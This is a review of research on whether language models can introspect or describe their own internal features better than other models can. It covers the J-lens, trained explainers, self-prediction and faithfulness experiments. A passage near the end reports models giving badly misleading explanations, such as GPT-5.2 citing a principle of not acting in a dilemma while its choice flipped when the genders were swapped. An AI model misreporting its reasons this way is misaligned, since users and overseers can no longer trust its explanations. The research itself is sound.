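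Dehaene and Naccache also had doubts, and Gurnee and colleagues ran further experiments in response. Information enters the brain's workspace abruptly, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in the model by feeding it a mixture of two country names. In early layers the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network it settled close to one country or the other. The lens had also seemed to show 25 concepts at once, which Dehaene and Naccache thought was high compared with the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

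Dehaene and Naccache's theory separates making information widely available from self-monitoring. Self-monitoring is closer to what a self-report requires, but the evidence for it is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept still usually appeared in the lens. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, but neither ever appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Dehaene and Naccache interpret this as similar to error monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because the words may be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure.

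### Replications on open models

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the linear Othello probes, and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, computing the lens from only 25 texts. Nanda reports in another of the three commentaries that swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named, and that telling the model to hold something in mind had a moderate effect on the lens's output. The experiments with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda says this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model's more limited abilities.

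On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. One would expect the opposite if the model were using the intermediate concept to find the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related directions. He is still convinced that models have a working memory of this kind, though he expects the lens to miss some of its contents and show others that are not there. The replication did not split concept vectors, so the 59% and 5% figures come only from Anthropic's own experiments on Claude.

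The LessWrong post *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* compares the J-lens with the older logit lens, which applies the model's scoring matrix directly to an activation from an earlier layer. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and using 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicts the next word less well than the logit lens in Claude, so a poor ranking of the next word is not a problem in itself. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a task where, according to the theory behind it, it should do better. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have a comparable reportable part.

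## Whether a model describes its own features better than another model does

A model has privileged access if it can describe its own internals better than an outside model can from the same evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as the human example. People can usually tell directly that they are hungry, while others have to infer it from what the person says and does. If a language model has this kind of access, its account of its own features should be more accurate than an outside model's. If the two accounts are equally accurate, the model may have relied on evidence available to both models.

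### What the comparison must hold equal

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

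For a fair comparison, both models need the same text, activations and training examples. They should also be about equally capable, or researchers should run the comparison in both directions. If each model describes its own features better than the other model does, greater ability cannot explain both results. An outside model that reads activations also needs a good way to convert them into its own format, or a poor conversion may make its descriptions worse.

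Similarity is harder to control for, because every model is more similar to itself than to any other. A model that predicts all models will answer as it does will be right about itself more often than about a very different model, even without examining either. The best model for comparison is therefore a near-copy, such as the same model trained from a different random initialization.

A fair test also requires that the answer can't be inferred from the text alone. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. In one, the labels described how strongly a model favoured a fact it had memorised over a false claim in the prompt. A simple classifier that was given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no access to the model's later layers was right in 50% of cases for Llama-3-70B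 and 57% for Gemma-3-27B. The models had scored 46% and 48%, so their success did not require privileged access to their own internals.

### Training models to explain features

Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran this comparison on features. Their target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the features were SAE directions that already had short labels in Neuronpedia, an online database. They trained several verbalizers, which they call explainers, in the same way:

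1. Insert a feature's direction into the explainer in place of a word, along with a question about what it means at a given layer.
2. Train the explainer to answer with the feature's label, such as "city names".
3. Test it on 1,550 features that were not in the training data.

In one of the two scoring methods, a language model compared each answer with the feature's label and gave it a score between 0 and 1. This method works only for directions that have a label.

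To compute the simulator score, another language model uses only the description to predict where the direction is active, as in the tests of SAE labels. Here it predicts a strength for each token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the measured activations. Because this score does not require a reference description, Belinda Li and colleagues could also test the explainers on two kinds of input they had not trained on: whole activations from web text, and the difference between the activations for two similar sentences. The table shows all scores multiplied by 100.

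| Explainer | SAE features, judge | SAE features, simulator | Whole activations, simulator | Differences, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted mapping | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random mapping | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
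| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The standard errors are about one point or less. On SAE features, Llama, the target model, scored only 6 points higher than Qwen according to the judge, but on whole activations it scored more than twice as high as Qwen. Llama also needed fewer examples to learn. With 0.8% of the training features, it had reached 71% of its final judge score, while Qwen had reached only 35% of its own.

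The judge's scores probably understate how good the explainers are. Belinda Li and colleagues checked 100 answers that the judge had scored 0 and found that only about 27 were clear mistakes by the explainer. For many of the others, the reference label was poor. On the simulator score, the target's descriptions did slightly better than the Neuronpedia labels, which scored 43.3.

### Self-knowledge or similar activations?

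Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access improves the descriptions. But Llama-3-8B, a different model from the target, did just as well as the target. The two models' activations on the same text are almost identical, with a similarity of 96.6%. In a second experiment, with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the judge gave Gemma's own descriptions a score of 43.5, compared with 57.1 for its instruction-trained version and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. These results suggest that a model describes features well if its activations resemble the target's, whether or not it is the target.

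Results from the two versions of the 70B model support this explanation. The model's activations are longer than the target's, so it needs a mapping to convert the target's activations to its own length. One version started with a random mapping. For the other, the researchers first fitted the mapping so that converted activations resembled the 70B model's own on the same text. The second version scored 33.8 on whole activations, compared with 12.6 for the first, although fitting the mapping gave the model no new knowledge of the target.

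Qwen's mapping was randomly initialised and trained only on SAE features. On whole activations, Qwen did worse than a lookup of the most similar training feature, so its mapping probably failed on this new kind of input. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that another model cannot read Llama's activations. In the reconstruction experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a smaller Qwen model read them slightly better than Llama did.

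Belinda Li and colleagues agree that similar activations correlate with better descriptions, which they measured themselves. They treat this similarity as the source of privileged access rather than an alternative to it. That is reasonable for practical purposes, because a copy of the target is a good starting point for getting good descriptions from little data. But the benefit of similarity isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because a sibling model has it too.

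Training changes the explainer's weights, as it does with other trained verbalizers. Belinda Li and colleagues accept that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they argue that explaining a fixed, existing model is more useful than requiring the explainer and the target to stay identical. When they trained only a limited set of added weights, the judge's score was 76.0, practically the same as with full training, so the change can be small.

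The results of two other tasks are harder to explain by the format of the activations. In one, the target completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" after researchers patch in activations from a sentence about Rome. The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what. In the other, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

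| Target | Task | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Patching | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Patching | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removing the hint | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in ability cannot explain the results. The hint task doesn't involve reading activations. In the patching task, Belinda Li and colleagues also trained explainers without the patched activation. Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2% on itself, in both cases more than the other model scored with the activation. This is probably because an explainer that began as a copy of the target can work out the target's answer by doing much the same computation. Sibling models were not tested on these tasks and might have done equally well.

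### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this kind of self-prediction by asking models questions such as what the second character of their response would be if they had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the first model's behaviour. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning and were tested on datasets not used in training.

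| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. Its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

A model could do well on such questions by memorising facts about itself during training. To test this, Binder and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour, using 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training changed the model's behaviour but included no questions about that behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%. A model relying on memorised facts would have matched the old behaviour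 more often.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first computing the answer they would give and then the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model can't compute a whole review before its first word. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would influence their own answers. Llama was right about itself in 74.5% of cases, and GPT-4o was right about Llama in 76.5%.

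Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation is a form of privileged access but deny that it is introspection in a strong sense. To answer the question about Mount Fuji, a model only needs to compute "Fuji" and find its second letter, which doesn't require representing anything about its own state.

### Grammar and word prediction

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. A model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two are very different. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without extra training, including some that differed only in their random starting weights.

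For pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, they measured each model's preference in two ways:

Δdirect = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

Δstated = log *P*("1") − log *P*("2")

In the first formula, *P* is the probability the model gives to the sentence itself. In the second, *P* is the probability that the model answers "1" or "2" when asked which sentence is better, averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model gives "The keys are here" a log probability of −20 and "The keys is here" −26, its Δdirect is 6.

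If models can report their own preferences, a model's stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-copy. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested this by correlating every model's stated preferences with every model's direct ones. After accounting for how similar the direct preferences of the two models in each pair were, they found no extra advantage for a model paired with itself. They found the same for word prediction, even with nonsense sentences and random words, where models have less reason to agree.

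The models could answer the questions, since their stated judgements of grammar were mostly correct. But for grammar, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A correlation this weak would make it hard to detect a small advantage for a model reporting its own preferences. Song, Mahowald and Hu also say that larger closed models might give a different result.

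### Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked a Gemini model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a "lightweight" form of introspection, because the temperature had influenced the sentence and the sentence had influenced the answer.

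Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated this experiment with four GPT and Gemini models but sometimes asked for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Models judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and none did better than chance.

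This is a clear failure of privileged access, but weak evidence about features. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores for the next token, so the setting is not in the model's activations. It leaves a trace only in the text, which anyone can read.

### Explanations that help others predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models without any special training in self-description. A model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain its decision. A second model then predicts what the first would decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

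gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 27B, explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 71.0% to 81.1%, a gain of 35%.

Any sensible explanation of the same decision might have helped the predictions as much as the model's own. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The predicting models also came from other families.

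| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

All five differences were statistically significant, but most of the benefit came from having any good explanation. Since the predictions were about 70% accurate without one, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in gain is only about 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points in accuracy. Some models could also draw on reasoning they had written before answering. The Gemma models, which had no such reasoning, showed the smallest advantage.

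The outsider was at a greater disadvantage here than in Binder and colleagues' experiment because, although it had made the same decision, it had not learned from thousands of the other model's answers. The result therefore shows that explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them, but an outsider that had studied the model's decisions might have explained them equally well.

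Some explanations were also badly misleading. In 5–15% of cases, depending on which model wrote the explanation, all the models that read it made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

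### Why the results can all be true

The results differ partly because some facts about a model are more specific to it than others. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On complete test sets, another model's activations usually worked about as well, because models tend to fail on the same questions. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics.

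Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage on factual questions comes from each model's own memory. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because on these questions any sign that the outside model will succeed leads to the wrong prediction about the other model. But the same problem affected the mathematics questions, where no advantage appeared. The experiment tested what probes could read, so it does not show that the models could report this information.

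Training affects whether a model can put such information into words. Qwen correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint in 8.9% of cases before training and 83.4% afterwards. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models that hadn't had this kind of training, so their negative result doesn't conflict with success after training.

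The result also depends on which other model is used for comparison. Binder and colleagues compared Llama with GPT-4o, a very different model, while Song, Mahowald and Hu used near-copies. A near-copy of Llama might have predicted Llama's answers as well as Llama did, just as Llama-3-8B described the target's features as well as the target did. A model can therefore have an advantage over most other models but not over near-copies of itself.

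In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey concludes from earlier self-prediction studies that models predict themselves better than other models predict them. Lindsey attributes this to a model's access to the abstractions it has learned, and does not think it shows explicit awareness of its own processing. This explanation also fits the results for features, except that a close sibling seems to share enough of those abstractions to describe the model's features just as well.
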